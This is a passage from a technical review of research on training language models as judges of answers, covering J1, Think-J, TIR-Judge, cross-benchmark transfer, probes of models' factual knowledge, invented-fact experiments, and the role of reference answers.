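Adding a reference answer to the prompt did not help a judge that had trained without one. Its agreement was only 73.1%, and it favoured whichever answer came first more often than before. Training on a mixture of examples with and without references fixed this, and agreement was 76.9% without a reference and 80.4% with one. So the original training had taught the judge to handle one particular prompt layout.

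### Three newer judges before and after training

Researchers have since trained judges to reason before giving a verdict, mostly with reinforcement learning. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. For 17,000 pairs, based on everyday requests, a language model produced the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version. The other 5,000 pairs each contained a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem.

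In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) trained their models with 9,832 examples. They first used 707 judgments written by DeepSeek's R1, then applied reinforcement learning to a dataset of human preferences. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained TIR-Judge, which can write and run short Python programs while it judges, on about 26,000 examples of chat, safety, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

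All three projects report results on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs, and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content without being swayed by style. Guessing scores 50% on both. The arrows show accuracy before and after training:

| Judge | Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 → 85.7 | 54.0 → 73.4 |
| J1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.4 → 93.3 | 69.5 → 82.7 |
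| Think-J 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 86.5 → 90.5 | 68.3 → 79.8 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 4B | Qwen3 4B | 86.0 → 86.7 | 75.3 → 80.8 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | Qwen3 8B | 87.0 → 89.1 | 77.9 → 83.7 |

Judgment training helped every model, and it helped more on RM-Bench, where style seems to have distracted the untrained judges. On RewardBench, Qwen3 4B without this training was already as good as J1 8B, which is Llama 3.1 8B trained on 22,000 pairs. The deficit this training corrected in Llama was mostly absent from Qwen, a newer model half its size, so ordinary training can apparently teach this skill too.

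RewardBench scores probably overstate the skill of the judges from two of these projects. Whitehouse and colleagues used the benchmark to choose which version of J1 to keep, and Huang, He and colleagues report whichever of their two reinforcement learning methods scored higher on it. J1's results on other tests are a better guide. On PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs of answers to exam, mathematics, coding and instruction-following questions, training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score from 54.7% to 59.2% and the 70-billion-parameter judge's from 65.7% to 72.9%. The smaller judge gained 4.5 points, compared with 16 on RewardBench, and still scored well below the untrained 70-billion-parameter model.

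EvalPlanner, an earlier method, shows that a gain on RewardBench can fail to carry over to another benchmark. It trained the same small Llama model on the same 22,000 pairs with a different algorithm. The model's RewardBench score rose to 83.0%, but it scored about 53% on PPE Correctness, slightly worse than the untrained model.

How much training improved J1's agreement with people also depended on model size. On a set of 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers, training raised the small judge's agreement from 56.4% to 60.3%, but the large judge's only from 65.9% to 66.3%. The larger model may already have learned what people tend to prefer, or the synthetic pairs may have contained little information about those preferences.

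### How far 707 examples went

Think-J is the best test here of what brief training achieves, because Huang, He and colleagues measured accuracy after the first 707 examples. They picked these from a larger set of preferences, keeping varied pairs that an untrained judge had got wrong in at least one of three attempts. R1's judgments consisted of long reasoning followed by a short explanation, and the researchers kept only the explanation. These are RewardBench scores:

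| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| 707 judgments by R1 | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Full training | 84.1 | 85.3 |

The 707 examples produced half of Llama's total gain and a third of Qwen's. That is fast, but most of Qwen's improvement came later.

Learning the format of a verdict doesn't fully explain the early gain. When Huang, He and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 random examples from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers, it scored 68.3%, no better than before training. With 1,000 random examples from their cleaner source, it scored 75.4%. Both sets should have taught the format, so the difference must come from what the examples showed about good and bad answers, unless the cleaner source also happened to resemble RewardBench more closely. This comparison comes close to the random-label control that a good test needs, although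 the noisy Chatbot Arena votes still carry some information.

R1's contribution was modest. Reinforcement learning without any of its judgments took Llama to 80.8%, a gain of 12 points compared with 15.3 for the full method. When the researchers kept R1's long reasoning as well as its explanations, the better of their two methods reached 81.4%, compared with 84.1% for the explanations alone. A small model may find it easier to build on a short explanation that names the deciding factor than on another model's long reasoning.

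Another experiment in the paper removed a penalty for verdicts in the wrong format. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 79.4% when trained without the penalty, compared with 90.5% when trained with it and 86.5% before training. The paper reports only accuracy for this run, so it isn't clear whether the model stopped giving readable verdicts or gave worse ones. Whitehouse and colleagues found no benefit from a similar reward for format. Still, the Think-J result shows that judgment training can create a deficit as well as remove one. Llama also got worse when trained on the human preference data to give verdicts without explanations. It scored 54.6%, far below where it had started, while Qwen gained six points from the same training.

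### Training with and without a teacher

Xu and colleagues made two versions of TIR-Judge to test whether its training required a stronger model. For the "Distill" version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs using code, and the researchers kept about 10,000 of its correct judgments. They trained the smaller model to imitate these, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

The "Zero" version never saw Gemini's judgments. It alternated between practice and imitation of itself:

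1. The model practised judging with reinforcement learning.
2. It judged each training example four times, and the researchers kept one judgment that was correct, readable and free of code errors, preferring short ones.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on these judgments.
4. The copy practised with reinforcement learning, and the cycle began again.

A correct verdict earned the full reward if the format and the code were also in order and a tenth of it if they weren't, while a wrong verdict earned nothing.

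The following averages cover six benchmarks: RewardBench, RM-Bench, PPE Correctness, JudgeBench, and one each for instruction following and code.

| Model and task | Untrained | Untrained, with code | Zero | Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, choosing between two answers | 63.7 | 62.2 | 76.4 | 75.2 |
| 8B, choosing between two answers | 70.0 | 67.1 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| 4B, scoring answers separately | 54.6 | 54.7 | 69.6 | 67.8 |
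| 8B, scoring answers separately | 64.2 | 55.8 | 70.5 | 71.2 |

The teacher made almost no difference. Compared with self-teaching, its judgments lowered the smaller model's average by one or two points and raised the larger model's by less than one. So the gains don't depend on knowledge from Gemini, although the Zero version had extra rounds of practice that may have made up for the missing teacher. The result agrees with Think-J, which kept most of its gain without R1's judgments, and with ScalePRM, which trained successfully on its own verdicts.

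The training labels can't have contained much knowledge either, since 26,000 choices between two answers hold at most about 3 kilobytes.

Xu and colleagues argue that their judges learned more than the format, because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model made formatting errors in less than 1% of cases. But that figure counts errors in running code and doesn't measure whether the model gave a usable verdict or used what it knew. The 4-billion-parameter model's scores illustrate the difference. When choosing between two pieces of code, it was right 34.5% of the time before training and 70.8% after. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so 15.5 points of the 36.3-point gain only brought the model up to chance.

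Part of the improvement also comes from running code. In one example, two models had to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. The untrained model counts 23 Os in the first letter and 20 in the second, then chooses the second for supposedly having more. TIR-Judge writes a program that counts 58 and 60. It also finds that the second letter isn't entirely in capitals, and chooses the first. Language models are bad at counting characters, so code removes a capacity deficit that more practice at judging would probably leave in place.

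Access to code lowered the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's average in both tasks, so the model had to learn when and how to use it. Xu and colleagues also trained judges on the same data without code. These did worse than those trained with code at reasoning and instruction following, and slightly better at judging chat and safety.

### Four judges on one another's tests

A judge with general evaluation skill should be able to handle new datasets and evaluation formats. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four published judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer at a time, and Auto-J to do both. The first three columns of the table show the percentage of correct comparisons, and the last shows the correlation with GPT-4's grades, where 1 would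 be perfect.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, untrained as a judge | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Huang, Qu and colleagues conclude that the judges are tied to the scheme they were trained on. The evidence is strongest for Prometheus, which beat GPT-4 at grading single answers but did very poorly at comparing two. When the researchers had it grade the two answers separately and then compared the grades, its score on JudgeLM's test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%, recovering much of the loss. Prometheus had kept some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but fine-tuning had left it unable to express that ability in a different format.

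The judges' skill carried over between datasets with the same format better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Auto-J outscored PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM.

The judges had also become worse at following instructions. When asked to explain before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM still gave the verdict first. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's score on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. When the researchers asked Auto-J and Prometheus to check only for factual errors, the judges did no better than with their usual prompts, which suggests they ignored the request.

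To find out what such training teaches, Huang, Qu and colleagues trained three more models on each judge's data: a Vicuna model that wrote its verdicts as text, the same Vicuna model with an added classification output, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of Vicuna's size that isn't built to write answers. On JudgeLM's test, the three models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% respectively. Their verdicts also resembled one another's far more than they resembled GPT-4's.

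This is some evidence against the out-of-distribution explanation. If fine-tuning mainly brought out an ability that a large language model already had, a small classifier without that ability should have done much worse. DeBERTa must have learned most of what this test required from JudgeLM's 100,000 examples, and the Vicuna models may have done the same. High accuracy on a test that resembles the training data is therefore weak evidence that training brought out a general skill. DeBERTa fell far behind on Auto-J's test, with 31.7%, but many answers in that test exceed its maximum input length.

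The models seem to have learned some surface cues. On four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent, the four published judges were right 16.5% to 46.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% to 76.6% for GPT-4. The test didn't include the judges' base models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning created this weakness or left it in place.

These judges date from 2023 and were trained to imitate labelled verdicts, often from one source. Newer methods appear to transfer better to other tests. Training Think-J 32B on a tenth as many examples as JudgeLM raised its score on Auto-J's test from 59.6% to 75.8%, whereas Huang, He and colleagues measured only 45.3% for the 33-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM. That version scored 66.6% on RewardBench, slightly less than Llama 3 8B without judge training, although it had agreed with GPT-4 about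 90% of the time on JudgeLM's own test. Some of the difference is due to Vicuna's age, and JudgeLM can also call a tie, which may have counted as an error. TIR-Judge can compare, grade and rank, but it was trained on all three tasks, so its range is little evidence of transfer to a format it has never seen.

### Newer answers and unseen questions

A judge in use also has to cope with the models it judges getting better. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges trained on older models' answers judge newer models' answers. They sorted nine open models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained judges of 8 and 24 billion parameters on answers from one group or the other.

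Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one both when it came first and when it came second. The judges learned from a stronger model's written judgments through imitation, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which contrasts good judgments with bad ones), or both.

Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. That could simply mean that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, so the reverse test matters. Write A_weak and A_strong for a judge's accuracy on answers from each group, and J_weak and J_strong for judges trained on each. The two shifts are

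F = A_strong(J_weak) − A_weak(J_weak)

C = A_weak(J_strong) − A_strong(J_strong)

If the only effect were that strong models' answers were harder by *d* points for every judge, F would be −*d* and C would be +*d*. On the mathematics problems, F was negative in every case and C was negative in all but one. Judges trained on strong answers did worse on the supposedly easier ones, so the mismatch itself must have hurt their performance.

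These judges had evidently learned something about the mistakes of particular models, since a judge that had learned only the form of a verdict would do equally well whoever wrote the answers. Similarly, the judge of programs in *V1* chose less well after practising on an earlier solver's work. The loss in accuracy was moderate. With DPO, retraining on strong answers improved accuracy on such answers by 7.6 points for the 24-billion-parameter judge and by 4.3 for one of the smaller ones. The gains were smaller with imitation alone. Judges retrained this way lost little accuracy on old answers and sometimes gained. For two of the three models, updating an old judge with strong answers worked almost as well as training a new one.

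Singh, Xu and colleagues also compared new questions with questions from the training set, using fresh answers to both. Nearly all the judges did worse on new questions, and the largest judge's score dropped most. The researchers read this as a failure to generalise, but the judges may instead have remembered the right answers to the familiar questions, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected of their verifiers. Larger models tend to memorise more, which would account for the largest judge's bigger drop. If so, the gap measures how much remembering specific answers helps a judge, and the score on new questions is the fairer estimate of its skill.

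All of these measures compare trained judges with one another, so they show how well the training carries over but not how much of the original deficit it removed.

### Hard pairs in JudgeBench

JudgeBench tests judges on answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Its labels depend less on taste, so it comes closer to measuring whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Whitehouse and colleagues used the 350 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o, and counted a verdict only if it was right with the answers in both orders. Training raised the small Llama's score from 32.3% to 42.0% and the large one's from 48.6% to 60.0%. DeepSeek-R1, without this training, scored 68.9%.

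Those gains combine two improvements. A judge can become better at recognising the right answer, or its verdicts can depend less on the order of the answers. The scores for each order show that training mostly made the small model more consistent. Before training, it was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other, an average of 54.9%. After training, it was right 63.1% and 51.4% of the time, an average of 57.3%. Average accuracy rose by 2.4 points, which could be chance with 350 pairs, while the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose by almost 10 points.

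A version of J1 that scores each answer separately can't be influenced by order, but it can give both answers the same score. The last column below estimates accuracy with a coin flip for every tie, or with the average of the two orders:

| Small Llama judge on JudgeBench | Strict accuracy | Ties | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers, untrained | 32.3 | – | 54.9 |
| Comparing answers, trained | 42.0 | – | 57.3 |
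| Scoring separately, untrained | 46.3 | 26.9 | 59.8 |
| Scoring separately, trained | 57.7 | 8.0 | 61.7 |

Here too, an apparent gain of 11 points shrinks to about two once ties no longer count as failures. The untrained model also did better when scoring answers separately than the trained model did when comparing them, so changing the question helped more than training on 22,000 pairs. This is what we would expect if the out-of-distribution explanation is right. In *V1*, however, comparing programs worked better than scoring them separately.

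The same calculation on the 12,700 pairs of PPE Correctness, where chance matters much less, gives gains of 4.4 points when the judge compares answers and 3.0 when it scores them separately. So the small judge got only a little better at recognising right answers. Something else must explain most of its remaining errors, and the advantage of the 70-billion-parameter model suggests that knowledge or capacity is part of it.

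TIR-Judge did better on JudgeBench. When choosing between two answers, the 4-billion-parameter Zero version rose from 63.9% to 73.7% and the 8-billion-parameter one from 67.5% to 72.0%. These scores are not comparable with J1's. Xu and colleagues list J1 8B at 42.0%, its score for being right with the answers in both orders, and give DeepSeek-R1 73.1% instead of 68.9%. In their table, the trained 4-billion-parameter judge matches R1, which is more than a hundred times its size.

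Larger trained judges scored higher. RM-R1, a family of reasoning judges from another group, scored 67.7% with 7 billion parameters, 76.2% with 14 billion and 78.4% with 32 billion, according to Xu and colleagues. All three sizes were trained on the same data, so a lack of training data doesn't explain why the smaller judges scored up to 11 points lower.

The subjects in PPE Correctness show where TIR-Judge's practice paid off. These are the 8-billion-parameter model's scores when choosing between two answers:

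| Subject | Untrained | Trained without a teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that a program can check | 58.4 | 80.8 | 22.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 80.2 | 94.0 | 13.8 |
| Basic programming | 57.8 | 68.8 | 11.0 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8 | 76.6 | 2.8 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 57.3 | 58.5 | 1.2 |

The gains are large on questions that a short program can settle and small on questions that require subject knowledge. The 4-billion-parameter model is a partial exception, since it gained 26.7 points in PhD-level science. But it started at 35.0%, so the first 15 points only brought it up to chance (50%).

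Xu and colleagues found a similar split on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers. The trained 8-billion-parameter judge beat Claude Opus 4, a much stronger general model, 84.1% to 74.9% in mathematics, but trailed it 64.8% to 82.7% on factual answers.

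## Judging factual answers: knowledge that labels unlock and knowledge that is absent

TIR-Judge's weakness on factual answers could mean that it never learned the facts, or that it learned them but doesn't use them in its verdicts. Factual questions are useful for telling these apart because a model can't reason out who wrote an obscure novel the way it can check a sum. If training on labels about some facts makes a model better at judging unrelated ones, it probably already knew the unrelated facts.

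Such labels can raise a judge's accuracy only up to a limit set by the facts it already knows. Suppose a judge has to pick the right answer from two equally plausible ones, and it knows the fact behind a share *k* of the questions. It can only guess on the rest, so its best possible accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. A judge that knows 60% of the facts can reach 80%. If it scores 70% before training, labels about other facts can add at most 10 points, and the 20 points between 80% and 100% require learning the missing facts.

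### A thousand graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to predict whether a given answer is right. They used Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The training data contained about 20,000 of the models' answers to questions from 16 public datasets, each graded right or wrong. The researchers compared three kinds of training:

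- In the first, a small neural network (a probe) reads the activations of the model's last layer, and the model itself doesn't change.
- The second adds LoRA adapters, so training can also change the activations.
- The third uses adapters too, but asks the model in words whether the answer is correct, and the model picks "i" for no or "ii" for yes.

They tested the results on MMLU, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open-ended version without the answer options. Their main measure of judging was AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing.

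Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods, which included asking the model whether its answer was true and how confident it was. On open-ended questions, 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000. More data kept helping, but each extra example helped less after about 5,000. Kapoor and colleagues plot AUROC and calibration (how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right) rather than the share of correct verdicts, so we can't calculate the share of the gap that training closed.

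The out-of-distribution explanation predicts this kind of levelling off, but the trained judges stopped improving well short of perfection, with an AUROC that averaged 71.6% over the six models in one comparison. Brief training seems to have brought out most of these models' limited ability to judge answers.

The skill carried over to new material. The training set contained almost no social science, yet the third method did about as well there as in other subjects. It also did well on open-ended questions after training only on multiple-choice ones, and it outperformed a probe trained on open-ended questions. Mistral 7B judged Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B judged its own.

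### What a classifier can learn from the question alone

AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a judge can score well just by predicting which questions are hard. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a friend who speaks many languages, some better than others. Someone who knows her error rate in each language can predict how likely she is to make a mistake by recognising the language, without understanding what she says.

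Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. Then 75% of its right answers are to easy questions, and 87.5% of its wrong answers are to hard ones. A judge that gives every answer to an easy question the same high score, and every answer to a hard question the same low one, has an AUROC of

0.75 × 0.875 + ½(0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) = 81%

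This judge ignores the answers, so if it had to choose between two answers to the same question, it would be right half the time.

To measure this shortcut, Kapoor and colleagues kept the questions and labels in the training data but replaced every answer with a wrong one. The model could then learn only which questions tend to have "incorrect" labels. The judge trained this way did about as well as the probe trained on real answers, but clearly worse than the third method. Question difficulty therefore explains much, but not all, of the trained judges' success.

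The probe's result is hard to interpret as knowledge drawn out of the model, because classifiers with no access to the model's activations did about as well. Those classifiers read general-purpose text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text made by a separate model. The shortcut may also explain some of the transfer between models. Mistral may judge Llama's answers well partly because the same questions are hard for both models.

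### Right answers in a model's activations

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, removed question difficulty from the measure. They compared only answers to the same question, and gave each judge the score

K = (number of pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (number of pairs)

where each pair consists of a right and a wrong answer. A judge that gives every answer to a hard question the same low score gets K = 0.

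They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. These questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and a larger model from another family marked them against the true answer. They then scored the answers in three main ways: by the probability that the model would write the answer, by the probability that it would call the answer correct when asked, and by a linear probe on its activations.

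The probe's training set contained 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with its right answer and a wrong one the model had also produced. Because every question appeared once with each label, the probe could not use a question's difficulty to predict the label. The researchers also removed overlaps between the training and test facts, so the probe could not have learned the test facts from its labels.

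The probe could still have learned the shortcut of preferring likely answers, because the right answers in training were the model's first choice, while the wrong ones came from highly random sampling. But scoring answers by likelihood worked worse than the probe on the test questions, so the probe must have learned something else as well.

The probe scored highest for all three models on all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than the K of the best method that used only the model's outputs. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Training on 1,000 questions worked almost as well as training on 2,000. The models evidently held usable information about these facts that direct questions did not bring out, so this was a format deficit in the broad sense.

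The models' activations always separated right from wrong answers best. Asking the model whether an answer was correct came second, ahead of using the probability that the model would write it. So these models already recognised right answers better than they produced them. By contrast, Sun, Yeo and colleagues' probe found no sign of the reasoning errors that their model had missed.

One of the paper's examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are Gemma's scores for six answers:

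| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

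The probe ranks the answers perfectly but scores all six below 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would reject them all and judge four correctly. Gemma would also judge four correctly, accepting both correct answers and two wrong ones. A judge that ranks answers much better can therefore give no more correct verdicts, unless someone also finds a suitable cut-off, which may differ between questions.

The probe also helped only modestly in choosing answers. On average, the models' single best answer was right 21.2% of the time, and the probe's choice from 1,000 answers was right 23.7%. A perfect judge would have scored 44.3%, so the probe achieved about 11% of the possible gain. For nearly half of the questions with a right answer in the pool, the probe ranked a wrong one first. Gekhman and colleagues suggest the model may have produced such right answers by guessing. If so, no amount of judgment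 training on other facts would help.

Some knowledge was hard for the models to express. When a model had never produced the true answer, the researchers added that answer to the pool of answers to be ranked. For 7.2% of questions, the model gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases, at least for questions about spouses, where the pool held more than 200 different answers on average.

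### Invented facts and verdicts without practice

These experiments can't show how a model came to know a fact, because nobody can tell how often the fact appeared in the model's training text. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

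They wrote ten sentences for each fact, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and trained eight models on them. The models were a smaller and a larger version of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Training adjusted all their weights.

After every pass through the data, the researchers asked the model three kinds of question. They asked it for the fact, such as the cure for the disease, whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and whether a wrong cure was correct, which the model had to reject. The model was trained only on the statements, not on any of these questions.

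All eight models could verify a fact before they could produce it. If they had needed practice at giving verdicts, they should have learned in the opposite order. At some points they verified facts well above chance while producing almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi-4 model kept one throughout. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed.

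Guessing gets half of the verdicts right but almost none of the answers, so the two scores are not directly comparable. A fairer baseline is solve-and-compare, in which a model answers the question itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. If it can produce a share *g* of the facts, it accepts a share *g* of the right answers and rejects nearly all the wrong ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of about (1 + *g*)/2. When *g* is close to zero, this is about 50%, so a model that verifies facts well above chance at that stage does better than it could by solving and comparing, and it has no evaluation deficit on these facts.

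Davidson and colleagues suggest that verifying is easier than answering because the model only has to choose between two outputs, while an answer has to be right at every token. If an invented name has five tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 80%, it writes the whole name correctly only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), though it may still recognise the name easily. Similarly, the judges tested by Oh and colleagues accepted right answers to trivia questions that they had answered wrongly themselves.

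This is strong evidence against a general difficulty with verdicts. If verdicts were too unfamiliar for a model to apply what it knows, a fact learned only from statements shouldn't have been easier to judge than to recall. But the earlier training of all these models probably included true-or-false questions and other verdict tasks. The experiment shows that such models need no further practice to judge a new fact, but it doesn't show how much practice they needed originally. Shrivastava and colleagues' random-label test suggests that models without instruction tuning do need some help with the format.

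The task was also easy. Each fact was short, took one step to apply, and appeared in ten wordings. The models could reason before giving a verdict, so they could recall the fact before using it. Davidson and colleagues point out that the difficulty also depends on the wrong answers. A model needs much less knowledge to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London".

### Facts that fade and facts that change

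The researchers then trained the models on unrelated real facts. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts, but their accuracy at verifying those facts fell more gradually and settled at a higher level. Larger models retained more, as did models that had trained longer on the invented facts before the switch. A model can thus fail to answer a question but still judge a proposed answer to it, even without training in that kind of judgment.

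Models failed to judge answers correctly when the facts changed. Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer, for example a different cure for the same disease, and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one and almost never the old one. But when asked to verify answers, they tended to accept both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

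This is a real evaluation deficit, because a model that always produces the new answer could reject the old one by comparing the two, with nearly 100% accuracy. A model that accepts both has a balanced accuracy of 50% on that pair. It seems to have judged pairings by their familiarity, and both were familiar. This would also explain why verification appeared first and faded last, since recognising a pairing requires a weaker memory than reproducing it.

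Davidson and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, which never stated that the old answer was wrong. Real news often omits this too. For example, an article about a new prime minister may not mention that the previous one no longer holds the post. Nor does a new answer always make the old one wrong, since a disease can have two cures. Strictly speaking, the models had never learned that the new fact replaced the old one, although they answered as if it had.

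### Share prices, scores and chart positions

Davidson and colleagues tested the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on real events from 2002 to 2024 to see whether the same pattern occurs in frontier models. They couldn't control what these models were trained on, so they used facts with different amounts of coverage. S&P 500 closing prices had the most coverage, NBA scores had less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers had the least.

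The results fell into three stages. With too little coverage, models could neither produce nor verify a fact. With more, they could verify it but not reliably produce it, and with plenty they could do both. Models reached the last stage for earlier years with share prices than with basketball scores, and they never fully reached it with lottery numbers. This pattern matches the experiment with invented facts, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't control coverage. A rough memory may also be enough to reject a wrong price or score if the error is large.

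For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. When judging proposed scores, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. Solve-and-compare would give about 75%, so here too the model judged better than it answered.

Whether such verdicts are useful depends on how often the proposed answers are wrong. If *α* is the share of wrong proposals, Davidson and colleagues measure

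usefulness = (1 − α) · P(accept | right) + α · P(reject | wrong) − max(α, 1 − α)

The last term subtracts the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. When half of the proposals are wrong, GPT 5.4's accuracy on these games is 84%, which is 34 points better than that judge's 50%. When only a tenth are wrong, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 80.8%, about 9 points worse than the 90% it would get by approving everything.

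More reasoning made no meaningful difference to how often the models produced or verified facts correctly, which is good evidence that missing facts, rather than too little thinking, limited these scores. It did change the kind of mistake they made, and the GPT models became more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. Smaller models in each family had a wider gap between verifying and answering, and they lost less of their ability to accept right statements than of their ability to reject wrong ones. The smallest GPT model, GPT 5.4 Nano, refused most requests for poorly covered facts but was less cautious when asked to verify them.

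The frontier models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly music chart, in a given week. The models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was picked at random from that week's top ten. The effect faded as the gap grew to five weeks. The models may have remembered that the song once held the position but been unsure of the date.

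### Judges that cannot answer the question

In practice, a judge often faces questions it can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how well judges do on these. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Of these questions, 160 were new ones about business and finance, and 40 were mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer against a reference answer that experts had written or corrected. An answer with any mistake counted as wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

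Five of the models then judged the answers, without any judgment training. They had either no reference answer, one they had written themselves, or the expert one. The table shows four judges' agreement with the analysts when marking one answer at a time. The measure is kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of verdicts that agree and p_e is the share that would agree by chance. Perfect agreement is 1 and chance is 0.

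| Judge | Judge could answer: no reference | Own reference | Expert reference | Judge could not answer: no reference | Own reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

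Three of the four judges did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly. An expert reference removed most or all of that difference. GPT-4o's kappa on these questions rose from 0.21 to 0.67, and Phi-4's from 0.07 to 0.57. The judges could already compare an answer with a correct one and give a verdict, but they lacked the correct answer. Some of these questions depend on facts, such as how an accounting standard treats short leases, and others on a calculation, so the judges may have lacked methods as well as facts.

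Having the judge write a reference first did not solve the problem, because a judge that gets the question wrong also writes a wrong reference. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, its kappa on the questions it had answered wrongly was 0.24, barely higher than without them. Benchmark developers have also used flawed references written by a model. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0, although it is 3.

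A good reference mattered more than a strong judge. Qwen2.5 7B, the smallest of the five, agreed with the analysts more with expert references than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. Some of this agreement may be due to the analysts using the same expert references. If a reference was too narrow, the judge and the analyst could both have rejected the same valid answer.

The judges also fell short on questions they could answer. On these, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.46 without a reference answer, and an expert reference raised it to 0.59. The judges may not have applied the analysts' strict standard, under which one wrong detail makes the whole answer wrong. A few labelled examples could plausibly teach that standard, though Krumdick and colleagues did not test this.

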